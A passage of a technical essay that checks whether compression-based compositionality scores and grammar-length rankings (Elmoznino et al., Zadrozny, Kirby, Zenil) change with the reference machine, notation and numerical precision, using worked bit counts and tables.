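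Müller proved that no such set can be uniquely natural. If the outputs of every machine in the set are permuted by the same computable rule, the resulting machines emulate one another exactly as the originals did, so the new set has equally good weights. He also claims that every other method must fail, but he argues this by analogy and doesn't prove it. In *Law without law* (2017), he fixed an arbitrary universal machine and noted that the resulting probabilities don't depend "too much" on the choice.

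Renaming can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two representations have the same given sentences, and the rule swaps their tables but leaves all other outputs unchanged. On the renamed machine, each table has the complexity the other had before, both with and without the sentences, so the representations swap scores. We could never tell which ranking is the natural one by looking only at how machines emulate one another.

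An engineer would reject the renamed machine because an ordinary language would have to store both tables to imitate it, but someone who started from the renamed machine could make the same objection to the ordinary one. We prefer the ordinary one because we share conventions for writing down numbers and tables. These conventions are enough for the argument of Elmoznino and colleagues, which requires only that acceptable languages be close to each other, not that one be best. They don't settle close comparisons like the one between joining and averaging, where both languages follow the same conventions and still give different answers.

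## Synthetic representations whose programs are known

Joining and averaging swapped places in the ordering because their programs differed by only a few dozen bits. Whether that can happen in practice depends on how many bits a real semantics takes, which nobody knows for a trained network. Elmoznino and colleagues avoided this problem by generating representations from programs they had written, so they could calculate each term of the score from a formula. They wanted to check that the score agrees with intuitions about compositionality. We can use the same formulas to add an interpreter's bits and see which scores and orderings change.

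### Representations built from a lookup table

The simpler kind of program draws a vector for each word from a normal distribution and stores the vectors in a table. It then draws N sentences of M words each, with every word equally likely. To produce each row of Z, it looks up the vectors for one sentence's words, joins them end to end and adds a little noise. All the numbers lie on a grid with spacing λ.

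Another setting, q, controls how much a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. If q is 1, each word has its own vector. If q is 2, the program splits the sentence into pairs of words, and the table has a vector for every possible pair. If q equals M, the table has an entry for every possible sentence, like the lookup table in the earlier examples. Elmoznino and colleagues call q the disentanglement factor, although a larger q means a less disentangled representation.

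With V for the vocabulary size and D for the length of a row, the four costs are as follows:

- The distribution over sentences takes $\log_2 V + \log_2 M$ bits.
- The sentences take $NM\log_2 V$ bits.
- The table holds $V^q \times Dq/M$ numbers, each of which takes $-\log_2$ of its probability under the bell curve.
- The corrections consist of N × D noise values, which the program encodes in the same way.

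The default settings are N = 1,000, M = 16, V = 10, D = 64 and q = 1, with grid spacing and noise level both set to 0.01. Elmoznino and colleagues changed one setting at a time and ran each setting with 10 random seeds. For comparison, they also computed topological similarity, a common heuristic measure of compositionality. It is the correlation, across all pairs of sentences, between the distance between two sentences and the distance between their corresponding vectors.

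| What increases | C(Z) | Topological similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length M | Rises | Falls |
| Vocabulary size V | Rises sharply, then falls | Falls |
| Row length D | Falls | Rises |
| Words per table entry q | Falls | Falls |

Elmoznino and colleagues argue that C(Z) follows intuition in every row of this table. If a representation of fixed length breaks down into more words, it has more parts. If the words get longer vectors, the representation becomes more expressive without any new combinations. A one-word vocabulary can't express anything, but with a huge vocabulary and short sentences, the expressiveness comes from the words themselves and combining them adds little, so the score should peak at a vocabulary size in between.

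Topological similarity agrees with these intuitions only for q, probably because it measures how evenly the words contribute to distances. When each word has only a few numbers, some pairs of words are much further apart than others by chance, which weakens the correlation. Longer word vectors reduce this variation, so the measure rises with D and falls with M. It doesn't use program lengths, so changing the reference machine doesn't affect it, but someone has to choose the two distance measures, and there is no theory to guide that choice.

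The comparison is somewhat one-sided because the trends in C(Z) follow from the formulas, and the seeds change only the particular table and noise. At the default settings, we expect the score to vary by only about 0.001 between seeds.

### The default case in bits

A number drawn from a bell curve takes about $2.05 + \log_2(\sigma/\lambda)$ bits on average, where σ is the curve's standard deviation, as long as σ is larger than the grid spacing. The table's numbers have a standard deviation of 1, so each takes 8.69 bits. The noise has a standard deviation of exactly one grid step, and each noise value takes 2.02 bits. The costs are then:

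| | Count | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and their distribution (P) | 16,000 words | 53,158 |
| Table | 40 numbers | 348 |
| Corrections | 64,000 noise values | 129,515 |

Rebuilding takes Q = 129,863 bits, and the score is about 1.41. The table, which is all of the semantics in these formulas, accounts for less than 0.3% of Q.

Elmoznino and colleagues leave the code for the uniform distribution and the code for using the table out of their formulas because they consider both small constants. The formulas also omit the routine that decodes the compressed sentences and noise. Nobody has counted the bits in this omitted code, but 500 is a reasonable figure to try, since it lies within the size range of Tromp's interpreters.

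| | Score | Score with 500 more bits in Q |
|---|---|---|
| With noise | 1.409 | 1.408 |
| Without noise | 154 | 64 |

With noise, the extra 500 bits of code change the score by about as much as a new random seed does. Without noise, Q is only the 348-bit table, and adding the same 500 bits to it cuts the score by more than half. Adding them to P instead raises the noise-free score only from 153.9 to 155.4.

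In a later paper, *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) propose a different score, which measures how much new structure appears when one models two parts of an object together instead of separately. They drop all constant and logarithmic terms and assume that the differences of interest are too large for coding overheads to change a comparison. They acknowledge that their experiments don't establish how stable the scores are across compressors. For the lookup tables, we can check the assumption about coding overheads one comparison at a time.

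### Which orderings a shared constant can reverse

Suppose every program needs the same t extra bits for its semantics. A representation with parts cost $P_1$ and rebuilding cost $Q_1$ then scores $1 + P_1/(Q_1+t)$. If it has at least as large a P as its rival and at most as large a Q, it stays ahead for every t. If it leads only because its Q is smaller, and its P is smaller too, the rival catches up at

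$$t = \frac{P_1Q_2 - P_2Q_1}{P_2 - P_1}.$$

A shared overhead can also reverse the order of two scores that are far apart. For example, a representation with P = 1,000 and Q = 100 scores 11, and one with P = 5,000 and Q = 1,000 scores 6. By the formula, the two tie when the overhead is 125 bits. When 500 bits are added to each Q, they score 2.7 and 4.3.

A shared constant can't reverse the orderings in most of the experiments' comparisons. When D or q increases, P stays the same and Q grows. When sentences get longer, P grows and the table shrinks.

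The vocabulary is different, because a larger one increases both P and Q. We can compute the scores of three vocabulary sizes, with the other settings at their defaults:

| Vocabulary size | No noise | No noise, 500 more bits in Q | Default noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 244 | 43 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 154 | 64 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 32 | 28 | 1.80 |

The vocabularies rank differently in each of the three columns. Without noise, the score peaks at 3 words. With 500 extra bits it peaks at 11, and with the default noise it keeps rising until the vocabulary reaches about 675 words. Only 118 extra bits are needed to tie the vocabularies of 3 and 10 words, beyond which their order reverses. The shortest interpreter in Tromp's table is slightly longer than that.

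The existence of a peak is robust, but its position varies. Elmoznino and colleagues appeal to the intuition that there should be a peak at some intermediate size, which isn't specific enough to determine which of these positions is right.

The calculation also doesn't match the published result. In a sweep over vocabularies of 2 to 100 words, the reported score peaks early and then falls, but at the listed noise level the formulas give a score that is still rising at 100 words. The runs must have included some fixed number of bits from noise or another source, because without it the formulas would put the peak at 3 words for every sentence length. In a separate experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues found that the peak moves to larger vocabularies as sentences get longer. A fixed number of bits above zero but below about 12,500 would fit both findings. Perhaps the plotted runs used less noise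 than listed.

Similarly, the score falls as rows get longer, as Elmoznino and colleagues report, but almost all of the fall comes from the noise. They explain it by saying that only the table grows. At the listed settings, however, lengthening the rows from 16 to 160 numbers increases the table from 87 to 869 bits and the corrections from about 32,400 to 323,800 bits.

### Representations built from a grammar

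Joining word vectors is a very simple way to combine them. Linguists usually describe sentences as trees, in which grammatical rules combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Elmoznino and colleagues based a second set of representations on trees of this kind.

Each word has a vector and one of five parts of speech, numbered 1 to 5 in a circle. The first word of a sentence has part of speech 1 or 2, and each later word's part of speech is one or two places further around the circle than the previous word's. A standard parsing algorithm turns the sentence into a tree. At each fork, the program joins the vectors of the two branches and multiplies the result by the matrix for the rule used there. The vector at the root, plus noise, is the sentence's row of Z.

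The experiments varied the grammar's width and depth from 1 to 4. Width is the number of phrase types at each level of the tree, and depth is the number of levels with phrase types of their own. There is a rule for every combination of types at a level, so increasing width or depth adds rules. C(Z) fell as either increased, which fits the idea that a language is more compositional if it expresses as much with fewer rules. Topological similarity followed this trend only loosely and varied much more between random draws from the same grammar.

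We can also estimate the bits here from the defaults, which are 1,000 sentences of 16 words, a vocabulary of 100 words, rows of 10 numbers, a width of 3 and a depth of 2. If the order of the two branches matters, this gives 43 rules. Each rule needs a matrix of 200 numbers, or about 1,740 bits, so the rules take about 74,700 bits. The word vectors take 8,700 bits and the noise takes 20,200. With a parts cost of about 85,400 bits, the score is about 1.82.

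| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score by width (depth 2) | 2.13 | 1.99 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| Score by depth (width 3) | 1.97 | 1.82 | 1.72 | 1.63 |

The semantics dominates Q in the grammar experiment, unlike in the default lookup table, so the experiment is a better test of whether the score responds to the complexity of the semantics.

Elmoznino and colleagues leave out the parser, which is surely longer than the code for using a table. They argue that its length depends on the number of rules in the same way as the matrices' length does, so leaving it out doesn't change the trend. That seems right, because listing which symbols a rule combines takes about ten bits, against 1,740 for its matrix, and the parsing algorithm is the same for every grammar. If the algorithm took 5,000 bits, the default score would fall from 1.82 to 1.79. The order of the grammars wouldn't change however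 long the parser was, because the sentences take the same number of bits in all of them.

### When the known program isn't the shortest

Elmoznino and colleagues write that they can compute C(Z) exactly in these experiments because they know the program that generated each representation. But C(Z) is defined by the shortest program, and the program that generated a representation may not be the shortest one that outputs it.

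The experiments with larger q show the difference. At q = 4, the table has an entry for each of the 10,000 possible four-word sequences and takes about 1.39 million bits, while writing out all the numbers in Z takes about 556,000 bits. The 1,000 rows contain 4,000 four-word sequences, so Z never uses most of the table's entries. At q = 8, the table would have 3.2 billion numbers. The formula gives a score of 1.035 at q = 4, and a program that simply lists Z has no sentences and scores 1. The trend therefore still holds, but the individual scores are no longer values of C(Z).

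Like Tromp's hand-written programs, these formulas give only upper bounds. *The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026), which compares ways of describing networks of interacting systems, treats the difference between two such bounds as at most a rough guide to the difference between the complexities.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) considers one-to-one mappings between objects and sentences. With m attributes of v values each, there are $v^m$ objects, and an arbitrary mapping amounts to an ordering of all of them. For three attributes with ten values each, an arbitrary mapping takes about 8,530 bits, while a mapping that assigns one word position to each attribute and one word to each value takes about 68. Because short programs are scarce, most arbitrary mappings are about as complex as their upper bound. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*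 (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about random encodings that give every object a different message.

This support for the trend in q depends little on the reference machine. A machine can be designed to give a particular arbitrary mapping a short program, but no machine can do so for most arbitrary mappings.

### What more data does

The additive constant should become unimportant as objects grow, so adding rows might make these scores independent of the machine. Elmoznino and colleagues don't report the limits for large N, but we can derive these limits from their formulas.

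Let s be the bits each row's sentence takes, n the bits each row's corrections take, F the size of the table, and b the extra bits that a given machine needs for the semantics. If we leave out the few bits for the distribution, which don't grow with N, the score is

$$C = 1 + \frac{sN}{nN + F + b}.$$

Without noise, n is zero and the denominator doesn't grow. The score then rises in proportion to N on every machine. If two machines need $b_1$ and $b_2$ extra bits, the ratio of C − 1 on the first machine to C − 1 on the second is

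$$\frac{F + b_2}{F + b_1},$$

which doesn't contain N. For the default table, with no extra bits on one machine and 500 on the other, the ratio is 2.44. At 1,000 rows the scores are 154 and 64, and at a million rows they are about 153,000 and 62,700. The constant does become a vanishing share of K(Z), as the theory promises, but the score divides K(Z) by a quantity that stays small.

More data doesn't settle the ranking either, because N cancels out when we compare two noise-free representations with the same number of rows. Adding 500 bits reverses the ranking of the 3-word and 10-word vocabularies whether Z has a thousand rows or a billion.

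With noise, the denominator grows along with the numerator, and as N increases the score approaches

$$1 + \frac{s}{n}$$

on every machine. For the default settings this limit is 1.410, so the score at 1,000 rows is already very close to it. The effect of 500 extra bits falls from about 0.0016 at 1,000 rows to less than 0.000002 at a million.

Unfortunately, F disappears from the limit together with b. The score stops depending on the machine because it stops depending on the semantics, which was supposed to distinguish a compositional representation from an arbitrary one. The different values of q make this visible:

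| Words per table entry | Table (bits) | Score at 1,000 rows | Score at 1,000,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 348 | 1.409 | 1.410 |
| 2 | 6,950 | 1.390 | 1.410 |
| 4 | 1,390,000 | 1.035 | 1.406 |

At a million rows, a semantics that stores 10,000 unrelated vectors scores almost the same as one that stores ten. This isn't what the definition was meant to measure, though it is defensible because a table used four million times is a small part of the description of the data. The limit has little practical importance for larger q, because at q = 8 the corrections would not equal the table in size until there were about 200 million rows.

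For an intermediate range of table sizes, the score responds to the semantics and hardly depends on the machine. The table has to be at least about as large as the corrections, which take 130 bits per row at the default noise level, and smaller than about 370 bits per row, because above that, listing Z would be shorter. None of the tables above is in this range at 1,000 rows. At 5,000 rows, the table for q = 4 is in the range and gives a score of 1.13, compared with 1.41 for q = 1. Adding or subtracting 500 bits doesn't visibly change either score.

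### Numerical precision as a coding choice

The limit 1 + s/n depends on n, which depends on how precisely we write down the numbers. Elmoznino and colleagues mention that Kolmogorov complexity applies only to discrete objects, but they think this matters little in practice because we can always store numbers to a finite precision. Although any finite precision is enough to define the complexity, the score depends heavily on which one we choose.

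Each time we halve the grid spacing, every number needs about one more bit, provided the noise is larger than the spacing. In the default case this adds 40 bits to the table and 64,000 bits to the corrections. It adds nothing to the sentences. If we keep the noise at 0.01 and change only the grid, we get:

| Grid spacing | Corrections (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,800 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 129,500 | 1.41 |
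| 0.001 | 343,600 | 1.15 |
| 0.0000001 | 1,194,000 | 1.04 |

The last row is roughly the spacing of ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1. As the grid gets finer, the score approaches 1, because recording the exact noise takes ever more bits. Changing the precision a thousandfold affects the score here far more than any of the interpreters considered so far. The invariance theorem does not cover this effect, since rounding to a different grid produces a different string, and the theorem applies only to the complexities of the same string on different machines.

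The precision of the grid can also reverse a ranking. On a grid of 0.01, the default representation scores 1.41, and one with 100 words instead of 10 and noise of 0.05 instead of 0.01 scores 1.38. On a grid of 0.001, the default scores 1.15 and the other scores 1.21. A finer grid acts like a constant added to every row, which lowers the score more for the representation with shorter sentences. More data can't correct this, because the extra bits grow with N just as the total length of the sentences does.

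Matching the grid to the noise, as the default settings do, makes every noise value take 2.02 bits whatever the size of the noise. The score for large N then becomes $1 + M\log_2 V/(2.02D)$, which depends only on the number of sentence bits per number in a row. Using this method to avoid the arbitrariness would require knowing in advance which part of the data is noise, and a researcher with activations from a real network doesn't know that. It depends on the sentences and the semantics, which computing the score is supposed to identify.

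## Small artificial languages ranked by grammar length

Linguists build toy languages with discrete meanings to study how structure arises, so they don't have to choose a numerical precision. Each language pairs a few meanings with a few signals and counts as simple if its grammar is short. There is no noise or grid, but linguists still have to choose a notation for the grammar.

### Zadrozny's definition

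In 1999 Włodek Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, returned to a result he had proved five years earlier, that one can turn any assignment of meanings into a compositional one. If μ gives the meaning of an expression, the standard definition requires that any two expressions s and t put together satisfy

$$\mu(s.t) = \mu(s) \oplus \mu(t).$$

Since ⊕ can be any operation, we can make each word's meaning a unique label and let ⊕ be a lookup table. Zadrozny points out that even single letters could have meanings under this definition.

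His example is a language with 10 verbs, 100 nouns and all 1,000 verb-noun sentences. Each sentence means an action performed on an object, except that "kick bucket" means to die. He compares several descriptions of the sentences and their meanings, and measures them by counting symbols:

| Description | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Word labels and a table for ⊕ | 29,990 |
| List of sentences with their meanings | 18,000 |
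| Grammar with classes of verbs and nouns | 283 |

The table satisfies the equation but is longer than the plain list. Zadrozny's new definition therefore keeps the equation and adds two conditions. The semantics must have the shortest two-part code of any that satisfies the equation, and no other such semantics may cover a larger part of the language. An idiom is excluded from the compositional part because including it would lengthen the description.

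Zadrozny quotes Herbert Simon's remark that the complexity of a structure depends critically on how we describe it, but replies that Kolmogorov complexity is invariant across description languages. This invariance holds only up to the translation constant. That is enough for his main comparison, because no sensible notation would close a gap between 29,990 symbols and 283, but his finer comparisons are less secure.

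The short grammar depends on a change of notation. Zadrozny starts with simple finite-state rules, which can't express that the verb in the sentence has to match the verb in its meaning, so the language has no short grammar in that notation. He then adds variables, which can express this but make the interpreter slightly larger. He leaves the interpreter out of the count because its size is constant, which is reasonable only when we compare grammars in the same notation. He also gives a description in lambda notation that takes 176 symbols plus an interpreter, while the closest grammar in his own notation takes 262. At seven bits per symbol, the difference is about 600 bits. Some of Tromp's interpreters are longer than that, so we can't tell which description is shorter without counting the interpreters.

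Zadrozny also concludes that the idiomatic word in "kick bucket" is "kick" rather than "bucket". In his notation, however, the grammar is 283 symbols long whether it treats "kick" or "bucket" as the exception. If a noun takes more bits to encode than a verb because there are more nouns to choose from, treating "kick" as the exception makes the grammar shorter by $\log_2 100 - \log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. His condition on coverage seems to favour treating "bucket" as the exception, which leaves 990 regular sentences instead of 900.

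### The 2015 model and its grammar code

*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) builds grammar length into a model of how languages change. The simulated learners initially prefer languages with short descriptions and update that preference as they observe other speakers. *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality* (Kirby and Tamariz, 2022) summarises how the result depends on a second pressure, the need to communicate. If speakers only pass the language on to new learners, every meaning ends up with the same signal. If the same two speakers only communicate with each other, they typically use an unrelated signal for each meaning. Compositional languages evolve when both pressures are present.

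The model in Kirby's lecture slides, *The evolution of compositionality*, has four meanings and four signals. The meanings are red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, written 02, 12, 03 and 13. The first digit stands for the shape and the second for the colour. The signals are aa, ab, ba and bb. Each language assigns exactly one signal to each meaning, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible languages.

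Keur (2026), in *How Cultural Transmission and Individual Learning Shape the Emergence of Compositionality*, uses the same languages and sets out the grammar code in detail. There are two kinds of rule. The rule S → AB says that a signal consists of a part A followed by a part B, and that its meaning combines theirs. The rule A: 0 → a says that part A expresses "square" with the letter a. To measure a grammar, one removes the arrows and other redundant marks, puts full stops between the rules and writes everything as one string. If the i-th character of the string is $l_i$, the length in bits is

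$$L(l) = -\sum_i \log_2 p(l_i),$$

where $p(l_i)$ is that character's share of the same string. A learner's initial probability for a language is proportional to $2^{-L(l)}$.

Keur gives an example of each of the three main types:

| Type | Signals for 02, 12, 03, 13 | Grammar as a string | Characters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | ab, ab, ab, ab | `S02,12,03,13ab` | 14 | 40.55 |
| Compositional | aa, ba, ab, bb | `SAB.A0a.A1b.B2a.B3b` | 19 | 59.20 |
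| Holistic | aa, bb, ab, ba | `S02aa.S12bb.S03ab.S13ba` | 23 | 67.29 |

We can check the compositional case by hand. A character that appears $n$ times among the 19 takes $\log_2(19/n)$ bits each time. S and the four digits appear once each and take 21.2 bits together. The letters a and b appear twice each and take 13.0 bits together, A and B appear three times each and take 16.0 bits together, and the four full stops take 9.0 bits. The total is 59.2 bits.

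If the degenerate language uses the signal aa instead of ab, its length under the formula falls to 38.55 bits because the string contains more repetition. Its initial probability is then four times as high, although its structure hasn't changed. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to state how often each character occurs, so the reader must already know these frequencies.

The degenerate language has the shortest grammar, but its signals don't help in working out the meanings, so grammar length isn't a compositionality score. Comparing grammar lengths makes more sense among the 24 languages that have a different signal for every meaning. Keur counts 8 of these as compositional and 16 as holistic. For a given table of meanings Z, the language-system scores of all 24 have the same numerator. With grammar length as the denominator, the compositional language scores 14% higher than the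 holistic one. The same gap of 8.09 bits has a much larger effect on the simulated learners, which initially assign the compositional language about 270 times the probability of the holistic one.

### Recounting in other notations

A fourth language uses aa for red squares and blue circles and bb for blue squares and red circles, so each signal is ambiguous and neither letter expresses a shape or a colour. Its grammar, `S02,13aa.S12,03bb`, takes 53.49 bits in the published code.

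We can recount all four languages in three ways. The first gives every character the same length. There are 11 different characters, so each takes 3.46 bits, and the reader doesn't need to know any frequencies. The second adds 10 bits to the published code for every rule. The third adds a built-in instruction J, which joins parts that each express a different feature:

| | Published code | Equal characters | 10 more bits per rule | Built-in join |
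|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | 40.5 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Two ambiguous signals | 53.5 | 58.8 | 73.5 | 53.5 |
| Compositional | 59.2 | 65.7 | 109.2 | 29.2 |
| Holistic | 67.3 | 79.6 | 107.3 | 67.3 |

Giving every character the same code length leaves the order unchanged. Adding more than 8.09 bits per rule puts the holistic language ahead of the compositional one, because the compositional grammar has five rules and the holistic grammar has four. At 8 extra bits per rule, the two are practically tied, with 99.20 bits for the compositional grammar and 99.29 for the holistic one.

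Adding ten bits per rule is plausible, since a program that stored each rule in a record of fixed size would measure grammars by the number of rules alone. With these ten bits added, each holistic language would start out almost four times as probable as each compositional one, and there are twice as many holistic languages. Speakers under pressure to communicate would then probably end up with holistic languages, although only a new simulation could confirm this.

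With the built-in join, the compositional grammar becomes `J0a1b.2a3b`. It no longer needs the rule S → AB or the names of the parts, so its length falls by half, to 29.2 bits. The ambiguous language can't use the join and falls in the ranking. The degenerate language can use it by giving both shapes the letter a and both colours the letter b, so its length also falls to 29.2 bits, making it as simple as the compositional language in this notation.

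The grammar lengths also depend on how we write the meanings. Suppose we keep shape as the first feature but replace colour with a feature that has one value for red squares and blue circles and another for blue squares and red circles. The first letter of the holistic language expresses shape and its second letter now expresses the new feature, so the language has a five-rule grammar of 59.20 bits. The language we called compositional now needs a list of 67.29 bits. This is a very small example of Müller's renaming argument.

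### Codes in other published models

Researchers in the same group have used more than one measure of simplicity, which gives a rough test of how much the code matters. Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, ranked an equivalent set of 256 languages without writing any grammars. With their settings, a language's initial probability is proportional to a weight. To calculate the weight, the factorials of the number of meanings each signal expresses are multiplied together, and the result is doubled once for each shape or colour that always has the same letter in the corresponding position. A higher weight means a simpler language.

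| | 2015 code (bits) | 2013 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate (aa) | 38.55 | 384 |
| Two ambiguous signals | 53.49 | 4 |
| Compositional, shape first | 59.20 | 16 |
| Compositional, colour first | 59.20 | 1 |
| Holistic | 67.29 | 4 |

The two measures differ on two comparisons. The 2013 measure ranks the shape-first compositional language above the ambiguous one, while the 2015 code ranks it below. In the 2015 code, the colour-first language has as simple a grammar as the shape-first one, but the 2013 measure ranks it below even the holistic language because that measure checks for shape only in the first letter. Smith and colleagues use a language of this kind as their example of a holistic one, but acknowledge in a footnote that it would be compositional if the features could swap positions.

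The simulations produced the same three outcomes in 2013 and 2015, even though the change of code altered the ranking. The pressure to communicate removes ambiguous languages, so their place in the ranking makes little difference. Among the unambiguous languages, the simplest are compositional under both measures, although the 2013 measure detects only half of them.

Kirby and Tamariz later used a still simpler code that counts how often each letter appears in the list of signals and ignores the meanings. The code works well for their purpose, which was to study how languages build words from a small set of meaningless sounds. A language with one repeated word takes 8 bits, one that recombines a few letters takes 16, and one with entirely separate words takes 24. But among the 2015 languages, the compositional language, the holistic language and the degenerate language with the signal ab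 all take 8 bits, because each uses a and b four times and the code cannot represent a link between a letter and a feature.

Compressing a language's signals doesn't necessarily compress its grammar. *Linguistic Structure from a Bottleneck on Sequential Information Processing* (2024) notes that Huffman coding, which gives frequent messages short codes, generally produces languages without systematic structure.

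Compositional languages also have compact descriptions in a different notation. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes an earlier model by Henry Brighton that represents each language as a network of states, which translates between signals and meanings one step at a time. Early languages in the simulation needed large networks and still couldn't express every meaning. The later, compositional languages could express every meaning with much smaller networks.

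Keur varied the strength of the preference for short grammars and found that compositional languages can come to dominate even when the preference is fairly weak, provided agents learn from several teachers. This is a different kind of test, because changing the strength multiplies every grammar length by the same number and so leaves their order unchanged.

### How the gap grows with the language

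The notation has so much influence here partly because there is very little to describe. If sender and receiver share a numbered list of the 256 languages, 8 bits can identify any of them. With a list of only the 24 unambiguous languages, they need 4.6 bits, and with a list of the 8 compositional ones, they need 3. By this count, a compositional language takes only 1.6 fewer bits to identify than an unambiguous one. Most of the 59 or 67 bits in the grammar code are used to write out rules.

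We can extend the code to larger languages. Suppose there are v features with w values each, and each signal has v letters from an alphabet of w. A compositional grammar needs one rule to join the parts and one for each value, or vw + 1 rules in all. A holistic grammar needs a rule for each of the $w^v$ meanings. The published formula then gives the following lengths:

| Features and values | Meanings | Compositional (bits) | Holistic (bits) | Rules, compositional and holistic |
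|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, 2 values | 4 | 59 | 67 | 5 and 4 |
| 3 features, 2 values | 8 | 95 | 199 | 7 and 8 |
| 2 features, 3 values | 9 | 91 | 176 | 7 and 9 |
| 3 features, 3 values | 27 | 146 | 773 | 10 and 27 |
| 3 features, 10 values | 1,000 | 553 | 39,174 | 31 and 1,000 |

A penalty for each rule can put the holistic language ahead only in the first row. The 2015 model uses this size, which is the smallest that can distinguish the two types. With one more feature, or one more value per feature, the compositional grammar also has fewer rules, so a larger penalty only increases its lead.

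The gap is 8 bits in the first row and about 38,600 bits in the last. The gap in the last row is more than four times the one we got earlier by counting possible mappings. Both of these gaps are far larger than the lengths of the interpreters Tromp wrote.

The gap grows because a holistic grammar has to list every meaning. The grammars of two mostly regular languages can stay close in length however large the languages become. In the last row, adding one idiom to the compositional language takes about one more rule. That rule has eight characters, or 44 bits if every character takes the same number of bits, which is shorter than any of Tromp's interpreters. If one large language has a single idiom and another has an irregular word order for one colour, which has the shorter grammar may still depend on the notation.

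## Short strings ranked by small Turing machines

In the examples so far, we changed the notation by hand to see whether the order changed. Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil, Fernando Soler-Toscano and Nicolas Gauvrit worked more systematically. They ran every Turing machine up to a certain size, ranked short bit strings by how many machines print them, and checked whether the ranking changed with the set of machines. This directly tests whether ordinary machines agree on what is simple, although it ranks strings by K(x) rather than by a compositionality score.

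### The coding theorem

Suppose we feed a universal machine coin tosses until it has read a complete program. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. If no program is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the machine prints a string s with probability

$$m(s) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=s} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The shortest program alone contributes $2^{-K(s)}$, so m(s) is at least that large. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin published in 1974, says that it isn't much larger:

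$$K(s) = -\log_2 m(s) + O(1).$$

The O(1) error stays below the same constant for every string. A string that many long programs print must therefore also have a short program.

We can find that short program by running all programs in parallel and tallying the probability found so far for each string. Each time a string's tally reaches a higher power of two, we reserve a new codeword for that string, with 21 bits for $2^{-20}$, 20 bits for $2^{-19}$, and so on. The tallies never add up to more than 1, so there is always room for the codewords. To decode a codeword, we repeat the process until that codeword is reserved and read off its string. The decoding instructions are the same for every string, so their length goes into the constant.

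### Running every small machine

A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape whose cells each contain a 0 or a 1. A machine with n states has 2n instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. An instruction either writes a symbol, moves the head one cell and sets the next state, or writes a symbol and halts. There are 4n + 2 possible instructions, so there are $(4n+2)^{2n}$ machines with n states. Each machine starts on a blank tape, and its output is the string of symbols in the cells that the head has visited.

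Delahaye and Zenil (2011), in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, defined D(n)(s) as the share of halting n-state machines that print s, and used $-\log_2 D(n)(s)$ as the complexity of s. They covered machines with up to four states. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, added machines with five states.

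| States | Machines | Different strings printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 2 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 22 |
| 3 | 7,529,536 | 128 |
| 4 | 11,019,960,576 | 1,832 |
| 5 | 26,559,922,791,424 | 99,608 |

The four-state machines print every string of up to 8 bits, and the five-state machines print every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings.

No program can decide in general whether a machine will halt. For machines with up to four states, however, work on the Busy Beaver problem has established the longest time that a halting machine can run. With four states the limit is 107 steps, so a machine still running after that will never halt, and D(1) to D(4) are exact. The limit for five states was unknown at the time, and one machine was known to halt only after 47,176,870 steps. Soler-Toscano and colleagues stopped every five-state machine after 500 steps. They used symmetries and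 simple tests for endless loops to avoid many runs, but the calculation still took 18 days on 25 processors.

They seem to have lost little by stopping early. They ran 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500, fewer than 2 in every 100 million of those that halted. They also fitted an exponential curve to the running times and estimated the chance of a later halt at about $6 \times 10^{-173}$, which can't be right because their own sample contains 50 late halts. The missing machines could matter for the rarest strings, though not for common ones. One 12-bit string has a complexity of 34.6 bits, so only about 4 in every 100 billion halting machines print it.

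The count favours simple strings because simple machines have many copies. If a five-state machine halts after using three of its ten instructions, the other seven can be anything, so $22^7$ machines, or about 2.5 billion, print the same string. Each further instruction used divides the number of copies by 22, which adds about 4.5 bits to the complexity.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues compared the values with the number of instructions that the smallest machine for each string uses, and found that the two agree (*Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, 2012). A table in Zenil's *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) shows the complexity rising from 2.5 bits for strings that need one instruction to 37.6 bits for strings that need ten, an average of 3.9 bits per additional instruction. This is close to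 what we would expect from counting copies, so the agreement is little evidence of whether a different kind of machine would give similar results.

### Agreement between sizes

Delahaye and Zenil report that D(3) ranks strings in the same order as D(2), although in their tables 001 is simpler than 000 in D(2) and more complex in D(3). They found that the order in D(4) differs from that in D(3) in 17 of 128 places, and that no string moves by more than 20 places. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.98. Soler-Toscano and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between D(4) and D(5) over 1,832 strings. Twenty strings moved by 600 places or more, and all of them had been tied with many others in D(4).

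These correlations mix strings of different lengths. Shorter strings nearly always rank ahead of longer ones, so the correlation would be high even if the machines disagreed about strings of the same length. When we compare representations, the tables are usually the same size, so the order within a length matters more. We can calculate that order from the published tables. A string always has the same count as its reversal and as the string with 0s and 1s exchanged, so we treat each group of these strings as one item.

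| Length | D(3) and D(4) | D(4) and D(5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 5 bits | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 6 bits | – | 0.97 |
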